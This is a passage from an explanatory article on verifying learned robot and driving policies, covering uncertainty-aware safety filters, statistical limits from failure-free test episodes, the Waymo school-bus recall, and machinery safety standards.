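The judge's standard can change too. A distance that is acceptable around warehouse staff may be unacceptable around children. Low and colleagues note that operators may become stricter over time, and cite their experiment with a hidden threshold of 50 instead of 25 as a test of changes in the threshold. But they trained new policies with the new threshold from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the threshold changes halfway through.

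One reply is to detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state of the world model, starting each from different random weights. Where training data are plentiful, the networks agree, and elsewhere they tend to differ. The program measures the disagreement between $K$ networks as

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k)$$

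where $f_k$ is the range of outcomes predicted by network $k$, and $H$ is a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If an outcome is truly random, such as the roll of a die, all the networks predict the same wide range. The two terms are then equal and $u$ is 0. If each network is confident but they predict different outcomes, $u$ is large. This separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary chance.

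In a simulated driving test whose training data contained no failures, a safety monitor built on this measure recognised 95% of the unsafe states. A version that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar, without considering the action that led to it, recognised 56%. Checking the state alone misses cases where the model wrongly predicts a safe return to the road, because the predicted state looks familiar.

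Seo and colleagues set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction on familiar trajectories. Their guarantee limits how often the program flags familiar situations by mistake, but it doesn't cover what share of unfamiliar hazards the program catches.

### How many clean episodes are enough?

Testing can put a limit on the failure rate. If each episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is the upper limit of the failure rate with 95% confidence:

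$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table shows how many episodes in a row must pass to support a given limit, and how long a person would take to watch them at 30 seconds each.

| Failure rate below | Episodes without a failure | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 250 hours |
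| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 25,000 hours |

One person working full-time would need about 14 years to watch 25,000 hours of episodes. A fleet running 1,000 episodes a day would need more than eight years to produce the required 3 million episodes, and a single failure among them would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million.

These figures assume a judge who notices every violation. If the judge misses a share $m$ of them, the limit becomes

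$$p \leq \frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

The limit doubles if the judge misses half the violations, and becomes thirty times as high if the judge notices only one in thirty, as with the hidden elbow in the earlier example.

A program could judge the episodes instead of a person, but the result would then cover only failures the program can detect. Suppose the program passes all 3 million episodes, and a person checks 3,000 of them at random and finds no problems. The human checks support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 1,000. Simulated episodes are also easy to produce in large numbers, but they only provide an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator.

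The episodes must also be independent and resemble those in later use. Three million runs in one warehouse provide little evidence about a second warehouse with a different floor. If a fault affects either all the runs at a site or none, 100 sites without the fault count as 100 observations, however many runs each contributes. The 95% upper confidence limit is then about 3% of sites.

New situations weaken the evidence quickly. If a share $q$ of episodes in use involves something that never occurred in testing, all of those could fail, and the limit rises to

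$$p \leq (1-q)\,\frac{3}{n} + q$$

With 3 million clean episodes and $q$ = 0.1%, the limit is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million.

A software update has a similar effect, because the clean episodes were collected with the old policy. A fleet that runs 1,000 episodes a day and receives an update every week never collects more than 7,000 episodes on one version. Even if all of them pass, they support a limit of about 1 in 2,300. A developer may well be right that an update changed nothing relevant, but this is an engineering argument that the episode count can't prove. Introducing each update on a few robots first reduces the harm if the argument is wrong.

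### Filters that check each action

Since testing can't rule out rare failures, developers often add a program that checks every action before the robot carries it out. A shield blocks actions that could break a written specification. A control barrier function does something similar with a number $h(s)$ that is positive while the robot has a safety margin and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows an action only if

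$$h(s_{t+1}) \geq (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For the cart from the earlier section, which needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, $h$ could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 3 m from the wall, the margin is 1 m. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the next action may reduce it to 0.9 m but no further, so the cart slows down as it approaches.

This filter protects the cart at every step, including during training, but somebody has to know where the wall is, how well the brakes work and that hitting the wall is forbidden. Such filters need an explicit specification and reliable models, as Low and colleagues point out, and nobody has a formula $h$ for an acceptable swerve round a pothole.

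The two approaches can still be combined. Some of the worst harms, such as pressing on a person with too much force, are among the easiest to write down as limits. A filter can enforce those limits while the policy learns subtler requirements from labels. A mistake in the policy is then less likely to injure anyone, though it can still produce behaviour that the judge would reject.

### Filters learned from labelled images

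Nakamura and colleagues replaced the written specification with labels. Their world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers $z$, called a latent state, and predicts how each action would change it. A person labels recorded images that show a failure, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give those states negative values. The program then computes a safety value for each state:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

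Here $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. The value is negative if the robot has already failed or if every available action leads to failure, so the states with negative values form the backward reachable tube. When the next state's value would fall below a small margin, the filter replaces the action with the one that leads to the highest value.

In a simulated task, the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. In one run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and left no run unfinished. A filter based on expected future cost did worse. At its stricter setting, a block fell in 22% of runs, and 70% of runs ended in neither success nor failure.

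The Skittles results come from only 15 runs per condition. With the filter, 4 of the 15 runs had a spill, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 52% for the spill rate. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value can all be wrong.

Image labels also judge single moments rather than whole episodes, so they can record that sweets are on the table but not whether a driver signalled before swerving. A later design, *AnySafe* (2025), lets the user change the constraint while the robot is in use by supplying an image of what to avoid. The filter then steers the robot away from states that resemble the image. The user no longer has to fix the failure set before training, but still has to be able to show the hazard in a picture.

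Seo and colleagues extended the filter to treat highly uncertain predictions as failures. In simulation, a robot had to remove the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
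| With uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

A filter that treats uncertainty as danger halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but one run in five still failed, and the filter replaced more than a third of the actions. A version that didn't distinguish lack of knowledge from randomness failed slightly less often (18% of runs) but left 28% of runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower when a physical arm played Jenga, and the uncertainty-aware filter again prevented more failures than one that ignored uncertainty. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unknown disturbs it.

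Conformal calibration can limit how often a filter accepts an unsafe action. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, examine how conservative this makes the filter. The filter gives every proposed action a danger score, and the developer sets the threshold using $n$ known unsafe actions. A new unsafe action then passes with probability at most $\delta$, as long as it comes from the same distribution as the known ones.

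As with the drone's warning system, a lower limit requires more unsafe examples, at least 9,999 for a limit of 0.01%. The limit applies to each unsafe proposal, not to each day or each robot. If a policy proposes 100 unsafe actions a day, a 1% limit allows an average of one a day to pass.

A filter can meet the limit and still be useless if it refuses too many actions. Mootz and colleagues trace part of this problem to the latent state. If the world model compresses a safe scene and an unsafe one into the same numbers, no filter that relies on those numbers can distinguish the two scenes. To measure the effect, they group similar states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to block the unsafe one. They define the overlap as the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells.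 They prove that this kind of filter must refuse at least that share of safe actions to block every recorded unsafe action.

They then compared three ways of using the safety labels in a visual navigation task. Training a separate image encoder on the labels alone gave the lowest overlap. With the same limit on accepted unsafe actions, the filter using this encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A separate encoder can recover details that the world model discarded, but only if the camera recorded them.

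### A driverless car and a stopped school bus

A written rule doesn't prevent every failure either. American traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended. In many states, whether a car must stop also depends on whether a barrier or median divides the road.

In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its driverless cars driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year, at least five of them after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025.

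These incidents illustrate several of the risks above, though they are not evidence about RLSF or TraCeS, which had no known part in the cars' software. The situation is a small part of all driving, so a high overall rate of acceptable trips could hide the violations. A judge would have needed to know the rule to reject these runs, since one who looked only for collisions would have accepted them. The first update did not end the violations, so the fix also needed testing around real buses.

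### What law and standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), as corrected in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as machines with such systems built in. It is unclear whether this wording covers a network that stops learning before the robot is sold, but it is a much closer match for a system that keeps retraining on new verdicts after the sale.

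If a separate force limiter protects people and the learned policy only controls how the robot does the task, the manufacturer can base the safety case mainly on the limiter. But if the learned constraint is all that keeps the robot away from people, the constraint itself has to meet the requirements for a safety function.

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, sets requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed monitoring. Engineers grade the reliability of these functions by performance level. Level d, a common requirement for robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 million hours without a failure, so engineers instead calculate the failure rate from component failure rates and built-in redundancy. No comparable calculation exists for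 how often a neural network will misjudge a scene while its hardware is working.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products including driverless cars, instead calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The developer is also expected to keep checking the argument against experience in use. Whole-episode judgements could serve as evidence in a safety case if the developer also documents who judged the runs, what the judges could see, how the runs were chosen and which version of the policy produced them.
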